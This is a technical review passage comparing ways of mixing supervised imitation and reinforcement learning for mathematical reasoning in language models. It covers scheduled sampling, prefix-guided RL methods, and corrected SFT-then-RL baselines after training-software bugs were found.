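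### Scheduled sampling and its flaw

Scheduled sampling changes only the student's input. At each position, the student reads the reference token from the training data with probability k, as in teacher forcing, and otherwise reads a token it has just generated. Bengio and colleagues lowered k during training, either linearly, exponentially or along an S-shaped curve. The target at position t is always token t of the reference trace, whatever the student generated before it.

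Huszár (2015) objected in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that this target is often wrong. Suppose half of the training traces for 17 × 24 begin with "17 × 20 + 17 × 4" and the other half with "20 × 24 − 3 × 24", both of which are correct. If the reference begins with 20 but the student samples 17, the remaining targets are still "× 24 − 3 × 24". The loss then teaches the student to write 17 × 24 − 3 × 24, which is 336 instead of 408.

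A short calculation shows how often this happens. Let a be the first number and b the number after the multiplication sign, and suppose that the student's own tokens can replace only a. If the student generates each a as often as the teacher does, the loss is lowest when the student predicts

$$p_S(b\mid a)=k\,p_T(b\mid a)+(1-k)\,p_T(b)$$

The last term is the frequency of b regardless of a. At k = 1 the prediction is right. At k = 0.5 the student writes 24 after 17 a quarter of the time, although 24 never follows 17 in the data. The loss is most misleading at k = 0, where the schedule ends, because the student then ignores the first number and half of its solutions mix the two methods.

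The reference can still help where only one value is correct. If the student writes 17 × 20 = 320, the last line of the reference still begins with 340, so the loss pushes the student towards the right total, even though 340 doesn't follow from the text before it. But two long solutions to the same problem soon stop matching position by position. DAgger avoids this problem because the expert gives the action to take after the student's own action. On-policy distillation avoids it too.

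### Soft teacher forcing

A recent method blends the two tokens instead of choosing between them. Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026), in *Soft Teacher Forcing*, start from the fact that a language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before processing it. They run the student once over the reference trace and record its next-token probabilities at every position. Averaging the embeddings with these probabilities as weights gives a "soft token" for each position. In a second run, the student's input is

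$$\alpha\times\text{soft token}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{reference token}$$

and the loss is the same as in SFT. The software draws α at random, usually close to 0 or 1, and there is no schedule.

In the multiplication example, the student gives probability 0.80 to the digit 4 and 0.15 to the digit 2 after "17 × 20 = 3". With α = 0.5, the input is 90% the embedding of 4 and 7.5% that of 2. The correct digit keeps most of the weight, so the next reference token is still a sensible target. This largely resolves Huszár's objection, at least when the student's predictions are good.

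Fahes and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, on four sets of mathematical questions. The accuracies are averages over five runs.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing (SFT) | 44.7 | 14.4 | 59.9 | 38.2 |
| Scheduled sampling | 46.4 | 15.0 | 59.8 | 39.5 |
| Soft teacher forcing | 49.3 | 16.2 | 61.5 | 42.1 |

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the method also raised the scores of six other models (1 to 9 billion parameters) by 2.1 to 4.1 points. It takes 42% more training time than SFT.

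The schedule seems to matter little here. Replacing reference tokens with soft tokens at a constant 50% rate scored higher than scheduled sampling on GSM8K (48.6) but lower on MATH (13.4).

The gains also seem unlikely to come from a smaller exposure mismatch, because the student computes every soft token from the reference prefix and so never has to continue from its own earlier mistakes. When Fahes and colleagues fed soft tokens back into the student one after another, which is closer to free-running generation, accuracy fell once the chain grew beyond a few steps. Random noise at the best strength reached only 45.6 on GSM8K, so the student's own uncertainty evidently adds something that noise doesn't, though it is unclear what. These solutions are also far shorter than a reasoning trace.

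### A retriever trained on its own choices

Training a model on its own output can make it worse even when the model doesn't generate text. In *S2LMR*, Hu and Ji (2026) studied retrievers that search a long document for the passages needed to answer a question. The retrievers pick one passage at a time, based on the question and the passages already picked. During training, the earlier passages can be the retriever's own picks, which are sometimes wrong, or the correct passages, as in teacher forcing.

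On a task that requires retrieving three passages in order, Hu and Ji increased the number of candidate passages from 100 to 400,000, or about 10 million tokens. The retriever trained on its own picks got the first passage wrong on 0.4% of questions at the smallest size and 10% at the largest, and the share of questions where it got all three right fell from 99.4% to 88.0%. A matched retriever trained on correct picks got the first passage wrong on less than 3% of questions throughout.

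Hu and Ji blame noisy supervision, because after a wrong pick the training signal for the next one no longer fits the history. This is close to Huszár's objection. The damage appears at the first pick, where the retriever has read only the question. Exposure mismatch can't affect that pick, so the noise must have made the whole model less precise. But the experiment lengthened only the text to search. The retriever still made three picks, so the result doesn't show how errors build up over thousands of steps.

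### Continuing an external trace in RL

Prefix schedules in RL avoid the problem of wrong targets because no reference token has to fit text that the student wrote. The software supplies the beginning of a correct trace, the student writes the rest, and an answer checker scores the result. In the multiplication example, the student might receive "17 × 20 = 340" and have to finish the calculation. A later mistake then lowers the reward unless the student corrects it.

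Prefixes also address all-wrong groups, because a student that always fails from the beginning may succeed when it starts halfway through a solution. Most of the methods primarily target this problem, and any effect on exposure mismatch is a by-product.

Six methods show the main variations. *UFT* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2025) uses the beginning of a solution as a hint that shrinks to nothing. Prefix-RFT (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, 2025) gives an external prefix to one rollout in each group of eight. *BREAD* (2025) starts rollouts from intermediate points of an expert solution. TRAPO (*Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization*, 2025) supplies longer prefixes where the student does badly. PrefixRL (*Reuse your FLOPs*) never trains on the prefix itself. *MOER* shortens the prefix over time and falls back to the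 whole external trace when the student's continuation fails.

| Method | Author of the prefix | Author of the rest | Tokens that get a gradient | Prefix length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFT | Human solution | Student | Prefix (SFT loss, small weight) and student's part (RL) | Random; average falls from 95% to 5%, then zero |
| Prefix-RFT | Teacher | Student | The 20% of prefix tokens where the student is least certain, and student's part (RL) | Random; lower limit falls from 95% to 5% |
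| BREAD | Expert | Student | Student's part (RL) | Chosen for each question |
| TRAPO | Teacher | Student | Prefix (softened SFT loss) and student's part (RL) | 0, 20%, 50% or 100%, depending on success |
| PrefixRL | Mostly an earlier copy of the student | Student | Student's part (RL) | Random between 40% and 80%, no decay |
| MOER | Teacher | Student, or teacher if the student fails | Prefix and the rest (softened SFT loss) | Falls from 100% to 10% |

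In Prefix-RFT, TRAPO and MOER, other rollouts in the group start from the question alone and use the usual RL loss. In these rollouts, the student trains only on its own prefixes from the beginning, and the schedule applies only to the remaining rollouts.

### Why hints make the search easier

Liu and colleagues prove that hints can reduce the amount of exploration enormously. They model a problem as a tree in which every step offers B choices and a solution has H steps. The student receives its reward only at the end. Without hints, for any RL method there is some problem on which it must try at least

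$$\frac{B^H}{4}$$

complete solutions before it succeeds half the time. With hints of random length, the number grows no faster than

$$\frac{B\,H^5(\log B)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the difference in reward between a correct solution and the best incorrect one (0.9 in their experiments).

With 10 choices and 20 steps, the lower bound without hints is 2.5 × 10¹⁹ solutions. With hints, the constants in the formal theorem give about 7 × 10¹² for a student that starts with no preference among the choices. Both numbers are impractically large, but the number with hints grows far more slowly as the number of steps increases.

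The student can learn the solution backwards. If the hint contains 19 of the 20 correct steps, the student only has to find the last one, and it can easily try all ten options. Once it knows the last step, a hint of 18 steps again leaves only one unknown choice. *Reuse your FLOPs* reports a similar result for PrefixRL and gives the same explanation.

The theorem doesn't support a gradual schedule, though. The algorithm in the proof draws every hint length with equal probability throughout training, and Liu and colleagues note that any distribution covering all lengths would do. They also give the student separate parameters for every point in the tree, so nothing it learns after one prefix carries over to another, and let it sample extra solutions from every branch along the way. The comparison is also for the worst possible problem, whereas a pretrained model starts with strong preferences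 and rarely has to search blindly.

### Hint schedules compared

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues reveal up to five sentences of a solution as a hint. The number of sentences is random with an average of 5p, where p falls along a cosine curve from 0.95 to 0.05 over 300 training steps, so questions near the end of those 300 steps usually come with no hint. The student then trains for 200 more steps without hints.

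They compared this with an earlier method that draws hint lengths uniformly throughout training. The table shows average accuracy over nine problem sets, and over separate training runs on three of them.

| Student | RL | SFT-then-RL | RL with uniform hints | UFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.25 | 7.28 | 7.36 | 9.45 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.08 | 11.70 | 18.65 | 22.23 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.15 | 17.34 | 28.02 | 30.93 |
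| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 3.29 | 2.20 | 3.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.01 | 4.79 | 5.03 | 3.72 |

UFT beat uniform hints with four of the five students, but it also adds an SFT loss on the hint, so the table alone doesn't show that the decay helped. In a separate trial that changed only the hint lengths, the cosine schedule without the SFT loss beat uniform hints but was still worse than SFT-then-RL, and for the smallest Llama model it was worse than SFT alone. Reducing the hints gradually therefore helped small students, but they matched SFT-then-RL only when the loss included the hint tokens.

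UFT's large lead over SFT-then-RL with the two bigger Qwen students is probably due to the data. SFT on these short, human-written solutions lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter student's average from 14.3 to 9.4 before RL began. Because the solutions are short and responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, the experiments provide little evidence about long reasoning traces.

### Learning from the prefix or only continuing it

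Prefix-RFT uses the 7-billion-parameter student and the R1 traces of the shared test bed. For the guided rollout, it draws the prefix length at random between a lower limit and a fixed upper limit. The lower limit falls from 95% of the trace to 5% during training, so early prefixes cover nearly the whole trace and late ones can have almost any length. At the end of training, the average prefix is still about half the trace.

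The completed rollout is grouped with seven unaided ones, and its advantage is calculated in the same way as that of LUFFY's whole external trace. Unlike that trace, the completed rollout can fail. Only the 20% of prefix tokens with the highest entropy contribute to the update, so that unfamiliar text doesn't dominate it.

Huang and colleagues report that their method averages 51.8 on the six benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for SFT-then-RL and 50.1 for LUFFY. Their tests of altered versions of the method are better evidence of how it works.

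| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| RL alone | 45.5 |
| Prefix supplied, but not trained on | 45.4 |
| All prefix tokens trained on | 45.7 |
| Constant small weight on prefix tokens, as in UFT | 43.8 |
| All eight rollouts start from the same prefix, which is not trained on | 33.8 |
| Full method | 51.8 |

Supplying the prefix without training on it made no difference. The gain appeared only when the student also imitated selected tokens of the prefix, which suggests that practice at continuing partly external text was not the main source of the benefit. Measurements on a 1.5-billion-parameter student support this, showing that Prefix-RFT moved it towards its teacher, R1. The student's loss on R1's traces rose from 0.67 to 0.81 during RL alone, but was 0.45 after Prefix-RFT, not far from the 0.35 that SFT reached.

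The version in which every rollout starts from a prefix scores low, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the difference between guided training and unguided testing. The method itself creates this mismatch, since the student never learns to start a solution unaided.

Huang and colleagues also compared the schedule with drawing prefix lengths uniformly between 5% and 95% throughout. The uniform version did worse, though still better than SFT or RL alone. The schedule may have done better simply because the student sees more of the ends of R1's solutions. With uniform lengths, a token 10% of the way through a trace falls inside the prefix 94% of the time, and a token 90% of the way through only about 6% of the time. Starting with nearly complete prefixes corrects this imbalance, which is one of the reasons they give for the schedule. Running the schedule in reverse would have covered the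 same tokens and tested whether the order matters.

The overall result hasn't held up well so far. *MOER* reran Prefix-RFT with the same student and data and got an average of 44.3, below RL alone.

### Prefixes that depend on the question

A schedule that depends only on the training step treats all questions alike, but the same share of a trace can make one problem trivial and leave another impossible. *Reuse your FLOPs* plots a student's accuracy on five hard problems as its prefix gets longer. Accuracy stays near zero until the prefix contains a key idea, such as a particular lemma, and then jumps. If the prefix is gradually shortened, the problem therefore stays easy until the key idea is cut, and then the student fails again.

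BREAD splits each expert solution into episodes at certain keywords and looks for a suitable starting point for each question. TRAPO divides the rollouts for a question into four small groups with increasing prefix lengths, by default 0%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the trace. It uses the longer prefixes when rollouts with shorter ones have done poorly.

An ablation in *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* shows which of these lengths matter. The averages are over the six usual benchmarks after only 100 training steps.

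| Prefix lengths of the four groups | Average |
|---|---|
| 0, 20%, 50%, 100% | 39.4 |
| 0, 10%, 80%, 100% | 39.2 |
| 0, 30%, 40%, 100% | 39.5 |
| 0, 20%, 50%, 70% | 37.6 |
| 10%, 20%, 50%, 100% | 34.1 |

Changing the two middle lengths had almost no effect. Removing the whole-trace group lowered the score by 1.8 points, and removing the unaided rollouts lowered it by 5.3. TRAPO apparently depends much more on including both ends of the range than on the exact lengths in between. No version dropped the middle groups entirely, so the results don't show whether partial prefixes are necessary.

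TRAPO can be fragile. When *MOER* re-ran it, responses became extremely long early in training and the final average was 2.0. *MOER* attributes this to too much external text, since up to four of the eight rollouts can contain some.

### MOER's schedule on a 6,000-token trace

MOER stands for "Mix-policy Optimization under Expert prefix guidance with selective Rollback". It keeps LUFFY's arrangement of unaided rollouts plus external guidance, but replaces the whole trace with a prefix of the teacher's reasoning. For the first 50 steps, the prefix contains all of the reasoning, and the student writes only the final solution. From then on, the share r of the reasoning it contains is

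$$r=0.1+0.9\left[\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\cos\left(\pi\,\frac{s-50}{S-50}\right)\right]$$

where s is the current training step and S the last one. If the teacher's reasoning has 6,000 tokens, the prefix shrinks as follows:

| Training completed after the first 50 steps | Share r | External tokens | Reasoning left to the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 6,000 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 5,209 | 791 |
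| 50% | 0.55 | 3,300 | 2,700 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 1,391 | 4,609 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 600 | 5,400 |

The last column assumes that the student needs as much text as the teacher. The cosine schedule shortens the prefix slowly at the start and end of training and fastest in the middle.

A tenth of the reasoning remains external even at the last step, so the guided rollouts never begin with the student's own text, as a real response does. The fallback adds more external text because the software discards any continuation that gives a wrong answer and trains on the teacher's whole trace instead. If this happens for 30% of questions at the end of training, the average external share is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1, or 37%, which is 2,220 of the 6,000 tokens. In the actual runs, this share fell steadily but was always above the scheduled value.

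How short the prefix becomes doesn't seem to matter much. Scores changed only slightly when the researchers varied the minimum share.

### MOER's ablation

The ablation in *MOER* comes closest to testing whether the decay works better than using whole traces. All versions in the next table except LUFFY use MOER's loss, which gives full weight to external tokens with a probability of at least 0.1 and reduces the weight of less probable ones. The scores are averages over the six mathematics benchmarks and over three general tests.

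| Version | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 48.4 | 57.3 |
| Whole traces, MOER's loss | 48.6 | 58.3 |
| Decaying prefixes, no fallback | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Decaying prefixes and fallback, RL loss on the student's part | 48.9 | 58.7 |
| Complete method | 49.1 | 59.0 |
| Whole trace only in place of a failed rollout | 47.1 | 57.7 |

Training with decaying prefixes alone scored 2.4 points lower than training with whole traces. The researchers stopped the run early because the success rate of its guided rollouts dropped to zero and its entropy exploded. The score of 46.2 comes from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, and a later one would have scored much lower. Because guided rollouts could fail, the student no longer had a reliable correct example for hard questions.

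The fallback restored stability. Its effect is the difference between 46.2 without it and 49.1 with the complete method. The 48.9 version isn't the right comparison because it also uses a different loss for the student's part of the guided rollout.

The complete method scored 0.5 points higher in mathematics than always showing the whole trace. More than half of that gain came from OlympiadBench, and the MATH-500 score fell. Sampling noise could account for a difference of this size. Huang and colleagues tested two finished models five times each, and the spread of their results implies a standard error of 0.2 to 0.4 points for a six-benchmark average, or up to about 0.5 for the difference between two averages. Variation between training runs would add to that. So in the most direct comparison available, shifting gradually added little or nothing to showing the whole trace every time. The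 complete method's 0.9-point lead over SFT-then-RL depends on a baseline that other researchers dispute.

The gain of 0.7 points on the general tests is similarly small. The entropy curves support the schedule somewhat better, because the student given decaying prefixes produced more varied output late in training than the one given whole traces.

### Uncertainty after an external prefix

MOER treats the student's continuation of an external prefix as off-policy text, even though the current student wrote it. The researchers argue that the prefix puts the student in a situation it would rarely reach alone. As evidence, they show that during training the student gives tokens in these continuations a substantially lower average probability than tokens in its unaided rollouts.

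The student samples these tokens from its own distribution, so their lower average probability after an external prefix suggests that its next-token predictions are less certain there. If two possible tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the average probability of the sampled token is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If both have probability 0.5, the average is 0.5.

Unfamiliar preceding text could explain this, but the continuation also starts later in the solution, where the choices may be harder. Having the student continue its own traces from the same positions would have separated the two explanations. The fallback also biases training because it keeps only the continuations that happened to succeed.

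With the ordinary RL loss on these continuations, responses grew too long late in training, although the mathematics average was only 0.2 points lower. This instability is a practical reason to treat the continuations differently. It also shows a weakness in using prefix schedules to fix exposure mismatch. In use, the student has to continue its own opening, but here it practices continuing R1's, which is apparently less familiar to it. As the prefix shrinks, more of the text before each token is the student's own, though that text still follows from R1's choice of approach.

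### PrefixRL and SFT-then-RL at equal compute

PrefixRL has no decaying schedule and no loss on the prefix. *Reuse your FLOPs* selected 1,000 problems that its main student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had failed in all 512 attempts. It continued sampling until it had one correct trace for each problem, then cut each trace at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. Training used the resulting 3,000 prefixed problems and the 1,000 original ones. All rollouts for a prefixed problem share the same prefix, so a high advantage means one continuation was better than another.

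In most runs, the student itself generated the traces before training. They are very unusual for the student, which almost never solves these problems, though they aren't strictly external.

The comparison with SFT-then-RL counts all compute, including the search for correct traces. PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy with half the compute. At the end of training, its accuracy on the original problems, without prefixes, was 45 percentage points higher for the Llama student and 30 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. On AIME 2025, which neither method trained on, PrefixRL scored 12 points higher.

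Part of the saving comes from the student not having to generate the prefix, so a batch needed less than half as many sampled tokens as in standard RL. The SFT stage was also at a disadvantage because it had only about 1,000 traces. It made the student's predictions far too certain, with entropy falling as low as 0.01 during the RL that followed. The researchers expect that avoiding this would require a much larger set of traces. The Llama student had also already gone through SFT on a large public set of reasoning traces before any of these experiments. PrefixRL therefore looks like a good way to continue RL on very hard problems after SFT, but the comparison doesn't show that it could replace SFT on the 46,000 traces of the shared test bed.

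### Transfer to problems without a prefix

The gains carried over to unprefixed problems even when the student trained only on prefixed ones. Accuracy rose first near the prefix lengths used in training, then at shorter lengths, and finally with no prefix. The researchers call this back-generalization. It was slower when training used only very long prefixes, but still measurable after 800 steps.

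The student did more than memorise the prefixes. In one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first nearly 90% of the student's continuations used it. That share fell steadily during training, while the share using an approach based on Dirichlet's theorem rose from under 2%. The same change appeared in the student's answers to the original problem, which it had never practised. Since the student uses the same parameters after every prefix, what it learns halfway through a solution can change how it begins one. The UFT theorem assumes separate parameters for every point in the tree, which rules out this kind of transfer.

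Back-generalization makes it seem less necessary to shorten the prefix gradually to zero. PrefixRL kept its cut points between 40% and 80% throughout training, and the student still got better at solving problems without a prefix. The Llama student also learned about as much from the prefixes of Qwen3, a different model family, as from its own, which suggests that unfamiliar text was not a serious obstacle.

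This is hard to reconcile with the trials of Prefix-RFT, in which a prefix without a loss brought no benefit and training from prefixes alone was harmful. Differences in the problems may explain some of the conflict. Plain RL has almost nothing to learn from on PrefixRL's problems, so any success is valuable, but it already does well on much of the shared test bed. The rollout groups also differ. Prefix-RFT compares one guided rollout with seven unaided ones, and the guided continuation gets credit for a success that may be due to the prefix. But this can't explain the harmful version, which used the same prefix for all eight rollouts, as PrefixRL does. The most likely remaining reason is that PrefixRL's Llama student had already learned to write long solutions through SFT, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not, and continuing R1's text never taught it how to start.

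### Replaying the student's own failures

All the methods so far supply prefixes of correct traces, which teach the student little about recovering from its own mistakes. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also replays failed attempts, to keep the success rate in each group near 50%, where the contrast between right and wrong rollouts is greatest. If one or two of eight rollouts succeed, the student generates a second group that continues from the opening of a successful one. If six or seven succeed, the second group continues from the opening of a failed one. The prefixes get no gradient.

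The prefix length depends on the student's results, not on any external trace. For questions the student mostly fails, the prefix gets shorter when the second groups succeed more than 53% of the time and longer when they succeed less than 47% of the time. For questions it mostly solves, the adjustments go the other way.

Zhu and colleagues varied the method with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on mathematics problems. They measured how many steps performance on ordinary rollouts took to converge.

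| Training | Steps |
|---|---|
| RL alone | 211 |
| Adaptive prefixes, successful attempts only | 186 |
| Adaptive prefixes, successful and failed attempts | 110 |
| Prefixes fixed at half the attempt, successful and failed | 131 |

Adding the student's own failed attempts saved 76 steps, while adapting the length to tune the handover saved 21. On AIME 2025, the full method scored 66.2% at its best checkpoint, compared with 59.0% for RL alone at the same step.

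Replaying failures should raise the recovery rate r in the two-state model, because the student gets a reward only if it recovers from a beginning that led to a wrong answer. Replaying may also save steps simply because it makes easy questions harder, which yields more groups with both right and wrong answers, an average of 80 per step instead of 72. But the version with fixed prefixes had even more of these groups, 85, and converged later than the adaptive one, so their number can't be the only factor.

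## Independent comparisons with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning

The case for mixed SFT-RL methods depends on how well SFT followed by RL performs, and most of the scores for that two-stage order came from researchers presenting their own mixed methods. In January 2026, the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* summed up the resulting view that running SFT and RL separately lets the bias from SFT grow too large and worsens the final result. Three months later, Limozin and colleagues showed that software faults had lowered the SFT scores behind much of this view.

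### Two faults in SFT software

A batch of long traces often doesn't fit into the memory of the processors that train a model. Training software therefore splits the batch into micro-batches, processes them one after another, adds up their gradients and only then updates the model. To save more memory, it can also move the optimiser's data to the computer's ordinary memory, a technique called CPU offloading. When offloading was switched on, a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, silently dropped intermediate micro-batches, so each update used only part of its batch. The fine-tuning tools TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory build on DeepSpeed and inherited the bug.

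OpenRLHF also averaged the loss incorrectly. Each processor calculated the mean loss over its own tokens, and the software then averaged these means as if every processor had handled the same number of tokens. If one processor has a trace of 1,000 tokens and another has one of 9,000, every token should have a weight of 1/10,000. Instead, each token in the short trace got a weight of 1/2,000 and each token in the long one got 1/18,000, a ninefold difference. The corrected code adds up the losses and divides by the total number of tokens on all processors.

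Limozin and colleagues found that the dropped micro-batches caused most of the performance loss. After they repaired both faults, SFT in OpenRLHF matched SFT in verl, a separately written training framework. This is strong evidence that the faults, rather than some other difference in settings, had lowered the scores.

The faults were in general SFT code, not in the code for the mixed methods, so they weakened only the SFT and SFT-then-RL results. SFT-then-RL was affected because its RL stage starts from the SFT model.

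Limozin and colleagues have more direct evidence for some of the five mixed methods they examined than for others. Yan and colleagues used OpenRLHF for LUFFY's SFT baseline, and the Prefix-RFT paper took its baselines from the LUFFY paper. The ReLIFT team used LLaMA-Factory but didn't release the exact configuration, and the HPT paper doesn't describe its SFT setup, so Limozin and colleagues assume that the same faults affected both baselines. SRFT's baseline was weak for another reason, a learning rate ten times lower than in the other papers.

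### The corrected scores

Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 46,000 traces of the shared test bed, first with three passes of SFT and then 500 steps of RL. SFT alone averaged 52.2 on the six mathematics benchmarks, and SFT-then-RL averaged 57.0. The best mixed method in their comparison, SRFT, scored 53.2.

The next table compares this with averages over the same benchmarks in other papers.

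| Source of the scores | SFT-then-RL | Paper's own mixed method |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 48.2 | LUFFY, 50.1 |
| Huang and colleagues | 48.2 | Prefix-RFT, 51.8 |
| Lv and colleagues | 46.5 | HPT, 52.7 |
| Limozin and colleagues | 57.0 | – |

Even SFT alone, at 52.2, now beats the published scores of LUFFY and Prefix-RFT and almost equals HPT's. The comparison with Prefix-RFT is relevant to the question of gradual shifts because that method follows an explicit schedule from long external prefixes to shorter ones. A model that finished all its SFT before starting RL on its own text scored 5.2 points higher than Prefix-RFT.

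The difference was far larger with Llama-3.1-8B, a general model that starts out much weaker at mathematics. On five benchmarks, SFT averaged 33.9 and SFT-then-RL 43.7. HPT was the best mixed method at 21.5, and the other four scored between 14.4 and 17.0. Three of the five mixed-method scores, including HPT's, come from the original papers, which used a different prompt format, but the format is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 points.

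Limozin and colleagues explain the gap by how often the student succeeds early in training. In a mixed method, a weak student has to learn mathematics and improve through RL at the same time, when most of its rollouts fail and provide little information. After SFT, the Llama student already solved about 60% of its training questions when RL began. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, it never got above 30% in 500 steps. The Qwen student started RL above 80%, a level it didn't reach with either mixed method. Unlike the benchmark scores, these success rates somewhat overstate the benefit of SFT, because the RL stage uses the same questions whose solutions the student has just studied.

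The result is less one-sided on three general tests (ARC-c, GPQA and MMLU-Pro), where SRFT leads with 62.5, ahead of SFT-then-RL at 59.9 and ReLIFT at 59.5. SFT-then-RL had scored only 44.8 on these tests in Yan and colleagues' paper, which made SFT look very harmful outside mathematics. With the score now at 59.9, most of that apparent harm is gone.

Some of what remains may come from answer formats. After SFT alone, the Qwen student scored 24.6% on GPQA, about the same as guessing among four options. Just 50 steps of RL on mathematics raised this to 39.6%. The student is unlikely to have learned much graduate-level science from those steps, so it may have learned to finish its answers in a form the marking program could read.

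### Compute and the amount of imitation

The RL stage can be much shorter. With a learning rate five times higher and only 50 steps, SFT-then-RL still averaged 55.6 in mathematics and 59.2 on the general tests. Limozin and colleagues estimated the training compute by counting arithmetic operations:

| Training | Operations (× 10¹⁹) |
|---|---|
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 3.63 |
| LUFFY | 6.65 |
| ReLIFT | 8.76 |

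SFT accounts for 2.43 of the 3.63. It's cheap because the student doesn't have to generate any text.

This comparison doesn't include the full 500-step version. At the same average response length, its RL stage would need ten times as much compute as the short version's, for a total of about 14.5, more than twice LUFFY's. The efficiency claim therefore applies only to the short version, which still leads SRFT by 2.4 points.

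The 50-step version also scores higher than SRFT's published results, averaging 60.9 against 59.1 on the five of the six benchmarks that SRFT's paper covers. This comparison is useful because Limozin and colleagues re-ran mixed methods with a single random seed and got scores below the published ones. Using the published scores doesn't change the ranking in mathematics.

These results show that a properly trained SFT-then-RL baseline is better than the mixed methods as published, but not that the order of training is the reason. The SFT-then-RL student makes three passes over 46,000 traces, so it trains on a complete trace 138,000 times, always with full weight. LUFFY trains its student on 64,000 traces, with reduced weights for many tokens, and ReLIFT uses fewer than 9,000. The SFT-then-RL student may have done better because it had more imitation training. A fair test of order would give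 both students the same traces, with the same repetitions and weights, and vary only when the traces appear.

Mixed methods use less imitation partly because their designers wanted to avoid the harm that SFT seemed to do. If faulty software caused much of that harm, some of this caution may have been unnecessary.

Limozin and colleagues trained only two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and only on mathematics. They also didn't test a mixed stage that starts from a well-trained SFT model, which they say might still help. PrefixRL offers some support for this, since it improved a student that had already gone through SFT, though it kept prefix lengths fixed instead of shrinking them.

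### Performance ceilings

A different group had reached a similar ranking in December 2025. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, asked how far each kind of training could go if RL continued indefinitely. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores during RL:

$$P(x)=P_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{A-P_{\text{SFT}}}{1+(x/C)^{-B}}$$

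Here x is the compute spent on RL, P_SFT is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling. C is the compute at which RL has produced half its eventual gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. Some of the fits also shift the starting point slightly. Ding and colleagues call the difference A − P_SFT "plasticity", meaning the most that RL can still add.

In one of their runs, the student scored 77.3 after SFT, and the fit gave a ceiling of 84.0 with C at 16 exaFLOPs (16 × 10¹⁸ operations). The fitted curve reaches about 80.7 after 16 exaFLOPs of RL, and the remaining rise to 84.0 is partly a prediction. On data held out from the fits, the curves were off by about 0.9 points on average.

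The main student was Qwen2.5-7B, a general model without the extra mathematical training of the model usually used. The table lists fitted ceilings for LUFFY and for RL alone, and the best reported scores for the other methods.

| Training | External traces available | Ceiling or best score |
|---|---|---|
| HPT | 37,000 | 60.0 |
| LUFFY | 37,000 | 72.7 |
| RL alone | None | 74.3 |
| SFT | 889,000 | 76.9 |
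| SFT-then-RL | 889,000 | 78.1 |

RL alone and the stable mixed methods improved fastest at first. Within 25 exaFLOPs they reached about 71.5, when SFT was still at 69.8, but then they levelled off while SFT kept improving. Someone with a small compute budget could therefore prefer RL alone or a stable mixed method, at least with this student model.

The performance of mixed methods also depended heavily on the student model. HPT did better than the other RL variants on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model its designers had developed it on, but worse than plain GRPO on the general Qwen2.5-7B. SRFT's scores fluctuated 2.6 times as much as those of RL alone. However, Ding and colleagues used the HPT team's implementation of SRFT, which had also scored below SRFT's published results when the HPT team tested it.

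For SRFT, they also ran the test that Limozin and colleagues left open, starting SRFT from an SFT model that had stopped improving. It failed to converge stably. This is evidence against adding a mixed stage after SFT, but it is not decisive, because plain GRPO collapsed from the same SFT model in a related experiment. RL worked there only when it skipped questions on which the rollouts were all right or all wrong, a filter that nobody tried with SRFT.

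The average score is weaker evidence about long reasoning than the list of benchmarks suggests. Ding and colleagues averaged over 2,157 separate problems, of which 1,317 (61%) are grade-school questions from GSM8K and only 50 are from the two AIME exams. Typical GSM8K solutions are too short for many errors to build up, so a method could be much better at 10,000-token responses and barely raise this average. The small differences between scores are also uncertain, because sampling alone can give each score a standard error of up to 0.9 points. In the table, adding RL to SFT raised the score by only 1.2 points.

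### Whether more data explains the result

The comparison gave SFT 24 times as many external traces as the mixed methods. Ding and colleagues defend this by pointing out that most of the RL and mixed runs stopped improving, or became unstable, before they had gone through their 37,000 traces once.

They also re-ran the methods on the full set of 889,000. RL alone and LUFFY both levelled off at about 71.0, slightly lower than before, while HPT rose from 60.0 to 68.6 and SRFT became more stable. But these runs lasted at most 400 steps with 64 questions per step. A mixed method could therefore have trained on at most 25,600 questions, less than 3% of the set, while SFT went through all of it several times. The re-run changed which questions the mixed methods drew from and how long their responses could be, but they still trained on far less data than SFT.

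A better answer comes from the opposite direction, by giving SFT less. Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned the same student on S1K, a collection of 1,000 carefully chosen traces. It reached 74.1 after only 2.3 exaFLOPs, which is above LUFFY's fitted ceiling with 37,000 traces. With Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker student, the gap is clearer:

| Training of Llama-3.2-3B | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.1 |
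| RL alone | 3.0 |
| LUFFY | 8.5 |
| HPT | 12.2 |
| SFT on 1,000 traces | 24.2 |
| SFT on 889,000 traces | 67.7 |
| SFT on 889,000 traces, then RL | 70.4 |

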